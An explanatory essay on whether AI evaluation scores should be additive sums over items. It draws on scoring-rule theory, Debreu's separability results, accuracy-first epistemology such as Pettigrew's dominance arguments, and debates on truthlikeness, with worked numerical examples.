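# Should AI evaluation scores be sums over individual items?

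## What it means for a score to add up over items

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system knows, what it can do or how it tends to behave. Most evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A language model works through the collection, a program (often another language model) marks each answer, and the evaluator publishes one number. That number is often the proportion of correct answers, according to *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This proportion is a rescaled sum, in which each correct answer counts as one, each wrong answer counts as zero, and the total is divided by the number of questions.

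A sum is easy to compute, and anyone who doubts it can check it against the individual answers. But summing assumes that the value of a set of answers depends only on the value of each answer taken alone. Economists have studied the same assumption for bundles of goods, and philosophers dispute it for sets of beliefs. Whether the assumption does any harm in AI evaluation depends on what people want the score for.

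### Items, item scores and totals

An item is the smallest unit that an evaluation scores separately, such as one multiple-choice question, one forecast or one programming task. The item score is the number that the marking rule gives to the answer on that item. A total is additive when it has the form

S = Σ wᵢ · sᵢ(aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the model's answer to item i, sᵢ is the marking rule for that item and wᵢ is the item's weight. The rule sᵢ can be as elaborate as the evaluator likes, and it can differ from item to item, but its value must depend on no answer other than aᵢ. Setting every weight to 1/n, where n is the number of items, gives the ordinary average.

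A set-level measure scores a whole set of answers in a way that no sum of marks on individual answers can reproduce. Suppose an evaluator tests consistency by asking a model whether Norway is larger than Italy and, separately, whether Italy is larger than Norway, awarding one point if the two answers differ and none if they are the same. The answer pairs yes–no and no–yes earn one point each, for a total of two, while yes–yes and no–no earn nothing. If each answer were marked separately, the two consistent pairs would have the same combined total as the two inconsistent pairs, because each group contains one "yes" and one "no" to each question. Marks on individual answers therefore cannot produce a total of two for one group and zero for the other.

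The evaluator could have treated the pair of questions as a single item. The consistency point would then be an item score, and the total for a benchmark of fifty such pairs would be additive. Any evaluation is additive if the whole evaluation is treated as one item, so calling a score additive is informative only when the items have been specified.

Some evaluations collect a credence, a degree of confidence in a proposition from 0 to 1, instead of an answer that is simply right or wrong. The most popular way to score credences is the Brier score, which squares the gap between each credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false) and adds up the squares over all propositions. A credence of 0.7 adds 0.09 to the score if the proposition turns out true and 0.49 if it turns out false. Lower is better on this convention, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility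 Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) puts a minus sign in front so that higher is better.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome makes it best for a forecaster to report her actual credence. Suppose her credence in rain tomorrow is 0.7 and she reports x. Her expected penalty is 0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x², which simplifies to 0.21 + (x − 0.7)² and is smallest only when x is 0.7. The expected penalty is 0.21 if she reports 0.7, 0.25 if she reports 0.5, and 0.30 if she reports 1. A scoring rule is strictly proper when, for every credence, reporting that credence has a better expected score than any other report. The gap without the square is not strictly proper. Her expected penalty would then be 0.7 − 0.4x, which falls until x reaches 1, so she would do best to claim certainty.

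According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an additive score is strictly proper exactly when the rule for each item is strictly proper, even if the rules differ between items. Under such a score, a forecaster has no reason to distort one answer to improve the score on another.

### Two models with the same total

Suppose a test has 100 questions in 20 groups of five. The questions in each group are related, such as five facts about one drug or five wordings of one question. Two models each get 80 questions right. Model A gets every question right in 16 groups and every question wrong in the other four, while Model B misses exactly one question in every group.

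| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right, of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Groups with all five right, of 20 | 16 | 0 |
| Groups with at least three right, of 20 | 16 | 20 |

A pharmacist who needs every fact about a drug to be right can use model A for 16 drugs and model B for none. Someone who asks each question in five wordings and takes the majority answer gets 20 right answers with model B and 16 with model A. Someone who asks a single question picked at random has an 80% chance of a right answer from either model, so the total is all they need to compare the two.

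A little algebra locates the disagreement. Let g(k) be the credit a user gives to a group with k right answers, with no credit for a group that is entirely wrong. Model A earns 16·g(5) and model B earns 20·g(4), so A is ahead exactly when g(4) is less than four fifths of g(5). Marking question by question sets g(4) at precisely four fifths of g(5), which is why the models tie. A user who thinks a nearly complete group is worth less than that should prefer A, and a user who thinks it is worth more should prefer B. The count of right answers cannot settle which user is correct. (A may have a further advantage if its four bad groups share a subject that people can recognise and avoid.)

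Real benchmarks show milder versions of the same thing. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the work behind NIST's summary, analysed results from 22 language models. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one made up of word problems about small tables and the other asking whether an argument is logically valid. Keller and colleagues separated the variation between questions from the variation across repeated attempts at the same question. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on any given question, but their performance differed more from one question to another. The reverse was true on the logic problems. An 83% average on the table problems is therefore closer to being reliable on most questions and unreliable on some, while the same average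 on the logic problems is closer to usually being right on a question, with an answer that may change on the next attempt.

Clustered mistakes like model A's do not make the total too high or too low on average, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, however strongly the terms depend on one another. For example, if one model gets each of the 100 questions right independently with probability 0.8, and another gets each group entirely right with probability 0.8 and otherwise entirely wrong, both have an expected total of 80. But the standard deviation of the total is 4 for the independent model and about 9 for the clustered one, so a single run of the clustered model gives a less precise estimate of its expected total. The expected number of complete groups also differs, at about 6.6 for the independent model and 16 for the clustered one. Error correlation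 therefore matters for calculating an accurate margin of error, and for uses that need several answers to be right at once.

### When a ranking can be written as a sum

Evaluators often care less about the score itself than about which model ranks higher. Suppose someone can rank all possible answer sheets from worst to best. Can the items be scored so that adding up the item scores gives the same ranking?

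Every additive score is separable, meaning that the value of one group of answers does not depend on the other answers. If two answer sheets agree on some items, replacing those shared answers with different shared answers does not change which sheet ranks higher, because the shared items add equal amounts to both scores. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that the converse holds under certain conditions. *Additive Representation for Equally Spaced Structures* (Wakker, 1991) states that a separable ranking has an additive representation if at least three components make a difference to it and the components vary continuously, as credences do. With only two components, the proof needs an extra assumption, the "hexagon condition".

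Separability requires more than that a right answer always score higher than a wrong one. Suppose an evaluator gives one point for each right answer and a bonus of three points for each group of five questions answered correctly. Correcting a mistake always raises the score. But compare getting question 1 right with getting questions 6 and 7 right, where 6 and 7 belong to another group that will stay incomplete either way. If questions 2 to 5 are all right, question 1 completes its group and adds four points, while questions 6 and 7 together add two. If question 2 is wrong, question 1 adds only one point, and questions 6 and 7 still add two. Which option scores higher depends on the answers to questions 2 to 5, which are the same under both options, so no item scores can reproduce the ranking.

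Right/wrong items need separate treatment because Debreu's theorem relies on continuity, which allows one component to be adjusted finely until it exactly offsets a change in another. Wakker describes a weaker assumption from mathematical psychology that can replace continuity. It requires that if one value of a component would overshoot a target and another would undershoot it, some available value hits it. A question marked only right or wrong can fail even this assumption, because it has no value in between.

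For such items, ranking answer sheets amounts to ranking sets of correctly answered questions. Separability becomes an axiom that the statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed for comparing probabilities: adding the same further right answers to two sets never changes which set ranks higher. De Finetti conjectured that any complete and consistent ranking with this property comes from adding up weights. With fewer than five items it does, as *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) recounts. With five it may not. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found the counterexample in 1959, and van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, set it out for items a to e:

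- c ranks below a and b together
- b and d rank below a and c
- a and e rank below b and c
- a, b and c rank below d and e

These four judgments fit into a full ranking that obeys de Finetti's axiom, but no item weights can produce them. Across the four lower-ranked sets, a, b and c each appear twice and d and e once, and the same counts hold for the four higher-ranked sets. If the items had weights, the lower sets would have to add up to less than the higher sets, although both totals contain exactly the same weights. The condition that does guarantee weights rules out every list of this kind, of any length. Chevyrev, Searles and Slinko (2011), in *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders*, describe this condition in terms of trading, requiring that no collection of lower-ranked sets can be turned into the corresponding higher-ranked sets by rearranging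 their elements.

This result probably matters little in practice, because an evaluator who starts by choosing marks and weights automatically satisfies every such cancellation condition. It matters to someone who starts with judgments about which sheets are better and looks for a formula that fits them. If those judgments violate separability, no additive formula can fit them. Satisfying separability on a handful of right/wrong items is good evidence that an additive formula exists, but not quite proof.

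Some totals that do not look like sums become sums after rescaling. The geometric mean multiplies n positive scores together and takes the nth root, and a few evaluators use it to combine benchmarks because it penalizes uneven results. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 have the same arithmetic mean as two scores of 0.6, but their geometric mean is about 0.52 rather than 0.60. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the scores' logarithms, and logarithms preserve the order of positive numbers. The geometric mean therefore ranks models exactly as a sum does, with log sᵢ as the item score in place of sᵢ. The equivalence fails when a score is zero, because zero has no logarithm. On right/wrong items, the geometric mean is 1 if every answer is right and 0 otherwise, and that ranking is not separable.

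### Four different complaints

People who distrust a benchmark total may have any of four complaints in mind, and each calls for a different repair.

Critics of a summed score may think the marks on single answers are wrong. *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example in which exactly one of three propositions is true. One person has credence 1/3 in each, and another has credence 0 in all three, ruling out every possibility. Adding up the gaps between credence and truth (1 for true, 0 for false) gives the sensible person a penalty of 4/3 and the other person a penalty of only 1. Adding up the squared gaps gives 2/3 and 1, so the sensible person gets the lower penalty. Since both methods sum over items, the fault in the first is in how it scores each item.

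Choosing an item score also means choosing how to score blank answers. If a right answer earns R points, a wrong answer loses W points and a blank earns nothing, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right exceeds W/(R + W). This threshold is 75% when R is 1 and W is 3. With no penalty for errors, the threshold is zero, so any guess that might be right raises the expected score.

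Item scores can also be wrong because of inconsistent marking. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how its own evaluation software and HELM, a public benchmark suite, marked the same items. The two agreed closely on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On other benchmarks they disagreed substantially about which answers were correct, and sometimes one was more lenient overall, so the disagreements did not cancel out in the total.

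Another objection is to how the items are weighted rather than how each one is marked. Someone may care more about a model's accuracy on fundamental physics than on the number of blades of grass in a park, and a weighted sum can accommodate that. A plain average also weights subjects, by how many questions each has, so with 300 chemistry questions and 30 law questions, chemistry counts ten times as much as law. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates the ability of models from their average scores on many benchmarks, acknowledges the same problem in how whole benchmarks are weighted. Splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight in the estimate, even if the questions and answers stayed the same.

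The items themselves may also be poor. Some have faulty answer keys, some test a skill other than the one advertised, and some have leaked into the training data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that such faults go undetected when evaluators publish only totals, and assembles more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items so that others can look for them. Even sound items may be a poor sample. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without enough evidence to tell whether they differ in generalized accuracy. The remedy is to choose and check items carefully. In *Best Practice* (2026), its guidance for outside evaluators, the International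 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, recommends reading test items by hand where possible and favouring a diverse set, so that quirks shared by many items affect the result less.

The remaining complaint is that a sum gives the wrong result even with good marks, sensible weights and well-chosen items, because what matters is a relation between answers. The pharmacist's objection to model B is of this kind, since no fixed set of weights would meet it for every model. Extra weight on the 16 groups that model A knows would put A ahead, but those weights would fail for a model that knew a different 16 groups. The test is separability. If the value of getting one answer right depends on which other answers are right, the objection is to adding, and the evaluator must either report a set-level measure or redraw the items so that answers which matter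 together receive one mark. Formal epistemology is of limited help here because additivity is often a premise of its arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* sets out one leading characterisation of accuracy measures, which starts from additivity and uses a further condition about calibration to work out which item scores are acceptable.

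## Is the accuracy of a set of beliefs the sum of its parts?

Accuracy-first epistemology tries to derive the rules of rational belief from the single assumption that credences, or degrees of belief, are better the closer they are to the truth. It mainly tries to justify probabilism, the claim that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability, so that someone who is 70% confident of rain is 30% confident of no rain. James Joyce gave one of the first such arguments in 1998, using a mathematical fact that de Finetti had noticed, and Richard Pettigrew has since extended the approach to rules about evidence and chance. Most of this work measures the accuracy of a set of beliefs by adding up the accuracy of its members, so philosophers have had to ask what justifies adding them.

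Pettigrew (2018) explains in *Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* that each argument combines a measure of inaccuracy, a principle of rational choice and a mathematical theorem. The argument for probabilism uses the principle of dominance. Someone who prefers carrying an umbrella both when it rains and when it is dry would be irrational to leave it at home. Likewise, a set of credences is irrational if some alternative set would be more accurate however the world turned out. The theorem has to show that every set of credences that breaks the laws of probability has such an alternative.

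Whether it does depends on the measure. Write c(X) for someone's credence in a proposition X, and w(X) for the truth value of X in a possible world w. An inaccuracy measure I gives a penalty I(c, w) to each set of credences c in each world w. The arguments that Pettigrew came to regard as the best placed three conditions on I:

- Continuity: in each world, I(c, w) changes without jumps as the credences change.
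- Additivity: each proposition X has a scoring rule s_X such that I(c, w) = Σ s_X(w(X), c(X)), summing over propositions.
- Strict Propriety: if p obeys the laws of probability and c is any other set of credences, then Σ p(w)·I(p, w) < Σ p(w)·I(c, w), summing over worlds.

Additivity requires the total to follow the additive formula from the previous section, with the weights absorbed into the rules. Strict Propriety requires that anyone with coherent credences expect them to do better on the measure than any others. This is the condition that made honest reporting the best policy under the Brier score, applied to a whole set of credences. A measure can meet some of these conditions without the rest. The sum of the absolute differences between credence and truth is continuous and additive but not strictly proper, and some continuous, strictly proper measures are not additive.

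### The melody argument

Pettigrew defended Additivity in his 2016 book *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*. Levinstein, in *Accuracy Uncomposed* (2017), quotes the central passage, although his own target is a different axiom in the book, about calibration. The argument has roughly this form:

1. The inaccuracy of a person's credences is their distance from the ideal credences, which are 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood.
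2. A person's credences are a collection of separate states, one for each proposition, and do not form an integrated whole.
3. The distance between two such collections is the sum of the distances between their members.
4. Therefore the total inaccuracy of a person's credences is the sum of their individual inaccuracies.

Pettigrew contrasts credences with a melody. He would not measure how far one tune is from another by adding up the differences between their notes, because a tune has an overall shape. If you play "Happy Birthday" a semitone higher, every note changes but the tune stays the same. He thinks credences have no such shape. Philosophers represent them with a single mathematical function, which makes them look unified, but the function is only a list that pairs propositions with numbers.

 

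The third premise is the weakest, because the value of separate things together can differ from the sum of their individual values. A left glove and a right glove are separate objects, but a pair is worth more than twice what either is worth alone. Similarly, credences could be separate states, and the accuracy of the set could still depend on how they fit together.

There is also more than one way to combine separate gaps. Straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of squared gaps, so it ranks sets of credences in any given world exactly as the Brier score does. But it is not additive, and taking the root makes it no longer strictly proper. For someone with credence x in A and 1 − x in not-A, the distance is √2 times the gap between x and the truth value of A, so it rewards exaggeration just as the plain gap does. A defender of adding can fairly reply that the Brier score is the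 better measure, but the reason is its propriety, not the comparison with melodies.

Pettigrew treated Additivity only as a presumption, which would fail if someone found a feature of whole sets of credences that mattered to accuracy but that no additive measure could reward. Some decision theorists explain risk aversion by changing the decision rule rather than the values of the outcomes. Pettigrew proposed to treat any apparent concern for the whole set similarly, so that it would have to follow either from the accuracy of single credences or from a different decision rule.

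### Merits that belong to the whole set

Suppose that A and B are either both true or both false. The ideal credences in them are then equal, so perhaps a person is more accurate for having equal credences in A and B. You can't tell whether two credences are equal by looking at only one of them. Pettigrew (2021), in *Accuracy-first epistemology without additivity*, uses this example to show that an additive measure can favour a merit that belongs to the whole set of credences and not to any single one.

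If A and B are both true, credences of 0.9 and 0.5 have a Brier penalty of 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, while 0.7 in each has a penalty of 0.18. If both are false, the penalties are 1.06 and 0.98. The saving is 0.08 either way. In general, for credences a and b with average m in two truths,

(1 − a)² + (1 − b)² = 2(1 − m)² + (a − b)²/2

so replacing both credences with their average always saves half the square of the difference between them.

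The reduction in penalty depends on holding the average fixed. The values 0.9 and 0.5 can form four pairs of credences in two propositions. When both propositions are true, the two equal pairs receive penalties of 0.02 and 0.50, and the two unequal pairs receive 0.26 each, so each group totals 0.52. Every additive measure produces the same kind of tie, because each group contains each credence in each proposition exactly once. The Brier score therefore does not reward equality itself. It penalizes large errors disproportionately, and moving both credences to their average shrinks the larger error.

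Some strictly proper additive measures even have the opposite effect, so whether a sum favours equal credences depends on the item score. One rule in a family that Pettigrew discusses in his 2018 replies to critics assigns an inaccuracy of 1 − 3x² + 2x³ to a credence of x in a truth and 2x³ to a credence of x in a falsehood. Under this rule, credences of 0.1 and 0.3 in two truths have a total inaccuracy of 1.756, while credences of 0.2 in each have a total of 1.792.

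### The dominance theorem

Coherence is a better example for defenders of additive measures. Some of probabilism's requirements apply to single credences, such as having credence 1 in a tautology. But it also requires that the credence in "A or B", when A and B cannot both be true, equal the sum of the credences in A and in B. This is a relation between credences, and a large class of additive measures favours it.

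Suppose someone has credence 0.7 in A and also 0.7 in not-A. Exactly one of the two propositions is true, so her Brier penalty is 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58, whether the true one is A or not-A. Credences of 0.5 in both would have given a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. She can work out that the second penalty is lower without knowing anything about A.

Plotting the credence in A on one axis and the credence in not-A on the other shows why. The two possible worlds are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent credences are the points on the line segment between them. The Brier penalty is the squared distance from a person's credences to the point for the actual world. The nearest coherent point to (0.7, 0.7) is (0.5, 0.5), and the line between these two points meets the segment at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.7, 0.7) to either world is the squared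 distance from (0.5, 0.5) to that world plus 0.08, the squared distance between (0.7, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.5). Moving to (0.5, 0.5) therefore lowers the penalty by 0.08 in both worlds.

For every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower penalty in every possible case. If a forecast is coherent, no other forecast does at least as well in every case. De Finetti proved this for the Brier score. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved it for every continuous, strictly proper rule, summed over any finite list of events.

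Predd and colleagues' example uses two events, E and F, where E cannot happen without F. For instance, E could be rain tomorrow morning and F rain at any time tomorrow. A forecast of 0.95 for E and 0.55 for F is incoherent, since E cannot be more probable than F. The table compares this forecast's Brier penalty with those of two coherent forecasts, the one in their example and the nearest one, which assigns 0.75 to both events.

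| | 0.95 for E, 0.55 for F | 0.6 for E, 0.9 for F | 0.75 for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in the morning | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| Rain only later in the day | 1.105 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| No rain | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

Both coherent forecasts beat the incoherent one in every row, but neither beats the other in every row. For rules other than the Brier score, the proof replaces squared distance with a Bregman divergence, a more general quantity. The divergence from one coherent set of credences to another set is the extra penalty that someone with the first set would expect from switching to the second. It is similar enough to squared distance for the same projection to work.

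This is the strongest evidence that a sum can capture a merit of the whole set. Levinstein concludes that a rational agent who wants only each credence to be accurate will end up with credences that obey the laws of probability. The measure doesn't need a separate reward for coherence.

### What the penalty does and does not catch

The theorem shows that incoherent credences always have a more accurate alternative, but a coherent set can still be less accurate than an incoherent one. Someone with credence 0.1 in A and 0.9 in not-A is coherent, but if A is true, her Brier penalty is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, almost three times the 0.58 of the person who believed both. If A is false, her penalty is only 0.02.

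We also can't tell from a total whether someone's beliefs are incoherent. A penalty of 0.58 on these two propositions might come from credences of 0.7 in both, or from a coherent person with credence of about 0.46 in whichever is true. In the first case, 0.08 of the penalty is avoidable, but the total doesn't separate that part from the rest.

The guarantee also requires the evaluator to score all the related propositions. Suppose a test asks about A but never about not-A. Any credence in A is coherent on its own, and a credence of 0.7 scores better than 0.5 if A is true and worse if A is false, so neither is better in both cases. A benchmark that samples one question from each cluster of related questions may therefore not be guaranteed to penalize a model that would have contradicted itself on the others.

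Which repairs count as improvements can also depend on the measure. In the 2018 replies, Pettigrew discusses an objection due to Aaron Bronfman, using a character called Phil who has credence 0.9 in a proposition and 0.2 in its negation. Under the Brier score, the coherent credences that beat Phil's whether the proposition is true or false put between about 0.842 and 0.852 on the proposition. Under the cubic rule described above, the range is about 0.879 to 0.886. No coherent credences beat Phil's under both measures, so someone who regards both as legitimate cannot point to one alternative that is certain to be better. Pettigrew answered by arguing for a symmetry condition that leaves the Brier score as the only legitimate measure, though he conceded that this might be stronger than the problem requires. The problem is less serious for an evaluator, since she chooses one scoring rule before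 the test.

### Doubts about Additivity

The philosopher Matthew Kotzen, in a 2018 commentary on Pettigrew's book, complained that Additivity excludes some plausible measures "more or less by fiat". Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism* (2019), find Additivity intuitive but not beyond question. They describe the asymmetric spherical rule, a measure that is continuous and strictly proper but not additive.

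Lewis and Fallis also give a counterexample to the Brier score. A detective is investigating a murder that Tom committed. Her credences are 1/7 that Tom did it, 3/7 that Dick did and 3/7 that Harry did. She then finds evidence that clears Harry and has no bearing on the choice between Tom and Dick, so her credences become 1/4 for Tom, 3/4 for Dick and 0 for Harry. Lewis and Fallis think she has obviously moved closer to the truth, yet her Brier penalty rises from 1.10 to 1.13. The penalty can keep rising through a long investigation. If she starts with the culprit and ten innocent suspects, considers each innocent suspect three times as likely to be guilty as the culprit, and clears them one at a time, her penalty climbs from 1.03 to 1.13 and drops to zero only when she clears the last one.

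The Brier score gives this result because she now has a credence of 3/4 in the guilt of one innocent man, and squaring makes one large error count for more than two moderate ones. Jeffrey Dunn has defended the result on those grounds. Lewis and Fallis accept that concentrating credence on one falsehood can make a person less accurate, but deny that this should outweigh eliminating a false hypothesis. They acknowledge that intuitions about such cases might vary.

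Even if they are right about the detective, adding need not be the problem. Pettigrew's list of measures includes an "enhanced log score", which gives a penalty of x − ln x for a credence of x in a truth and x for a credence of x in a falsehood. It is additive, continuous and strictly proper. Since the detective's credences in the three suspects add up to 1, her total penalty is 1 minus the logarithm of her credence in Tom's guilt. It falls from 2.95 to 2.39 when she clears Harry. On the three hypotheses alone, then, the complaint applies to the Brier score's rule for single credences.

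The problem can return when the evaluator also scores compound propositions such as "Tom or Harry did it". Suppose the detective starts with 0.01 for Tom and 0.495 for each of the other two suspects. Clearing Harry raises her enhanced log penalty from 9.97 to 11.84 when it is summed over all eight propositions that the three hypotheses generate. So whether her score improves depends partly on which propositions are in the sum. In *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, Park replies that Lewis and Fallis's conclusions are somewhat hasty, and that additive rules such as the Brier score can satisfy another version of their principle.

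Pettigrew came to doubt the presumption in favour of adding, and in his 2022 paper he calls it "a flimsy basis for an argument". Philosophers had shown that additive measures could reward two merits of whole sets, coherence and equal credences in propositions with the same truth value, but nobody had searched systematically for others. He seems right, since two successes, one of which depends on the choice of item score, give little reason to expect that additive measures can reward every such merit.

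### Dominance without adding

Pettigrew responded by trying to do without the premise that accuracy is additive. His theorem states that if a measure of accuracy is continuous and strictly proper, whether or not it is additive, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate in every possible world.

His proof was wrong, although the theorem is true. Nielsen, in *On the Best Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism* (2022), found the errors and gave a correct proof. The method resembles the projection for the Brier score. For an incoherent set c and a coherent set p, let D be the expected inaccuracy of c minus that of p, with both expectations taken under p. Strict Propriety makes D positive. Let p* be the coherent set that minimizes D. When all the penalties are finite, switching from c to p* lowers the penalty by at least this minimum D in every world. With the Brier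 score, D is the squared distance between c and p, and the saving of 0.08 in the earlier example is an instance.

Pettigrew was wrong to infer that D has a minimum from the assumption that it is strictly convex (its graph curves upward throughout). Some measures give infinite penalties, such as for credence 0 in a truth, and then D may not be strictly convex. Strict convexity also doesn't guarantee a minimum. Nielsen's counterexample is a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that equals (x − 1)² everywhere except at x = 1, where it jumps up to 1. Its values get arbitrarily close to 0 but never reach it, so it has no minimum. Nielsen showed that D has a weaker form of continuity that guarantees a minimum, and he handled infinite penalties separately.

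Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, independently reached the same generalisation by a geometric argument. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, replaced continuity with a weaker condition and proved that no weaker condition is enough. He also constructed a strictly proper measure with a sudden jump that violates the condition. Under such a measure, some incoherent credences can have no coherent rival that dominates them, so the theorem needs something close to continuity as well as Strict Propriety. All of these results concern finitely many propositions. Nielsen (2022), in *Accuracy and Probabilism in Infinite Domains*, extends the question to infinitely many.

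Pettigrew's example of a measure that the older theorem does not cover is the logsumexp score. Let S = 1 + Σ e^c(X), summing over propositions. The score is

I(c, w) = −ln S − [Σ (w(X) − c(X))·e^c(X)] / S

(The January 2021 version of the paper has a plus sign before the fraction, but Strict Propriety requires a minus.) Every credence enters S, so the effect of changing one credence on the penalty depends on the others. Suppose A is true and the evaluator scores only A and not-A. Lowering the credence in A from 0.9 to 0.5 adds about 0.035 to the penalty if the credence in not-A is 0.1, and about 0.087 if it is 0.9. Under the Brier score, the same change adds 0.24 in both cases. The logsumexp score still penalises incoherence. For example, the penalty for credences of 0.7 in both propositions is about 0.003 higher than for 0.5 in both, whichever is true.

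A defender of probabilism therefore no longer has to defend Additivity. Pettigrew's related argument about learning from evidence still assumes that the inaccuracy of a person's earlier credences should be added to that of her later ones, and he left open whether that assumption could also be dropped. The theorem gives no reason to prefer non-additive measures to additive ones, or the reverse. Every additive measure that met the old conditions, including the Brier score, also meets the new ones.

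The larger class includes measures that explicitly penalize incoherence. One example adds (a + b − 1)² to the Brier score for credences a in A and b in not-A. This penalty is zero for coherent credences, so a coherent forecaster still expects her own credences to score best, and the measure remains continuous and strictly proper. It is not additive, because expanding the square produces the term 2ab. With the penalty, credences of 0.7 in both propositions score 0.74 instead of 0.58 (lower is better). This measure is useless to a philosopher who wants to explain why coherence matters, because using it assumes that coherence matters. An additive measure gives a more informative derivation. Circularity is not a problem for an evaluator who already knows that contradictions matter to the people who will use a model. She can penalize contradictions directly without giving a coherent forecaster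 any reason to misreport.

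## Which beliefs to count, and how much each should weigh

Every sum in the previous section runs over a set of propositions that someone has to choose. That choice can determine whether a score gets better or worse, as it did for the detective under the enhanced log score. Leaving a proposition out is the same as giving it zero weight, so choosing which beliefs to count is part of choosing the weights.

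### The weather in two vocabularies

In 1974 the philosopher Pavel Tichý suggested judging a false theory by how many basic facts it gets wrong. He used a toy language with only three basic facts: whether it is hot, whether it is rainy and whether it is windy. David Miller objected that the count depends on which facts one treats as basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) sets out the example, comparing two false theories when it is in fact hot, rainy and windy.

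| Question | "Cold, rainy, windy" | "Cold, dry, still" |
|---|---|---|
| Is it hot? | wrong | wrong |
| Is it rainy? | right | wrong |
| Is it windy? | right | wrong |
| Is it hot if and only if it is rainy? | wrong | right |
| Is it hot if and only if it is windy? | wrong | right |

The first theory makes one error about heat, rain and wind, and the second makes three. If we ask instead about heat and the two "if and only if" conditions, the first makes three errors and the second makes one. If we ask all five questions, each theory makes three errors.

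Logic gives no reason to prefer either set of three questions, even though the last two questions look like artificial compounds. The answers to either set determine the answers to the other. Someone could treat "hot if and only if rainy" as basic, call it "minnesotan", and define rain as the condition in which it is hot if and only if it is minnesotan.

A defender of the ordinary count can reply that heat, rain and wind are natural properties and minnesotan weather is not. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that developed science has to tell us which properties are natural. But if this reply is right, nobody can estimate a theory's distance from the truth without first knowing the right vocabulary. Suppose you learn only that it is rainy. In the ordinary vocabulary, "cold, rainy, windy" must then be closer to the truth than "cold, dry, windy", because they differ only about rain. In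 the other vocabulary, "cold, rainy, windy" may be further away. If the truth is hot, rainy and windy, it makes three errors in that vocabulary and "cold, dry, windy" makes two. Evidence about which properties enter into causal relations might help identify the right vocabulary, and one could then weight the candidates by their probability.

Tichý denied that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. In the ordinary one, "hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, rainy, windy" are neighbours, because they differ on only one basic condition. In the other, they are as far apart as possible, because they differ on all three. If a possibility is partly defined by its neighbours, then no translation between the vocabularies is exact and the two error counts don't conflict. But then two groups of forecasters could respond to the same weather with corresponding theories, and one group would be near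 the truth while the other was far from it. Avoiding that result requires treating some vocabularies as better than others, which leads back to natural properties.

The appeal to natural properties is convincing enough for the weather, but it is harder to apply to a benchmark. An evaluator might ask whether each of ten drugs is safe in pregnancy, or whether pairs of those drugs are alike in safety. A model that calls every safe drug unsafe and every unsafe drug safe fails every question of the first kind but passes every question of the second. The best way to choose between them is probably by how people will use the answers. A patient deciding whether to take one drug needs answers to the first kind.

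Another option is to count every proposition that the vocabulary can express. Three yes/no conditions allow eight states of the weather, and each of the 256 sets of states corresponds to a proposition. The two vocabularies generate the same 256 propositions, so it no longer matters which one we start from. But every complete but false theory is then right about exactly 128 of them, so the score can't distinguish a theory that is nearly right from one that is badly wrong. This happens because adding the theory's own state to a proposition's set, or removing it if it is already there, changes whether the proposition is true according to the theory, but not whether it is actually true. The propositions therefore form pairs, and the theory is right about exactly one in each pair.

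### Closeness to the whole truth

Verisimilitude, or truthlikeness, is how close a whole theory is to the whole truth. Karl Popper wanted to define it to explain how science could progress through a series of false theories. He proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without more false ones, or fewer false consequences without fewer true ones. Tichý and Miller independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. If a theory with a false consequence f gains a true consequence t, it also gains the false consequence "t and f". If it instead loses another false consequence g but keeps f, it also loses "if f then g", which is true because f is false.

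Tichý instead defined distances between possible worlds and judged a theory by the worlds it allows. One version takes the average distance of those worlds from the actual one. In the weather example, "hot, rainy, still" is at distance 1, while "it is either hot or not" allows all eight states, whose average distance is 1.5. So a false theory can be closer to the truth than a true statement that gives no information.

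Summed accuracy can fail to reflect verisimilitude, or closeness to the truth. The solar system has eight planets, so someone certain that it has seven is surely closer to the truth than someone certain that it has one. The first person is right that there are at least six planets and that there are between four and nine. But the second is right that there are either one or eight, and that the number is either above seven or below five. Schoenfield (2022) explains in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude* that the two are right about exactly the same number of propositions. Their unweighted Brier scores over all the propositions are therefore equal.

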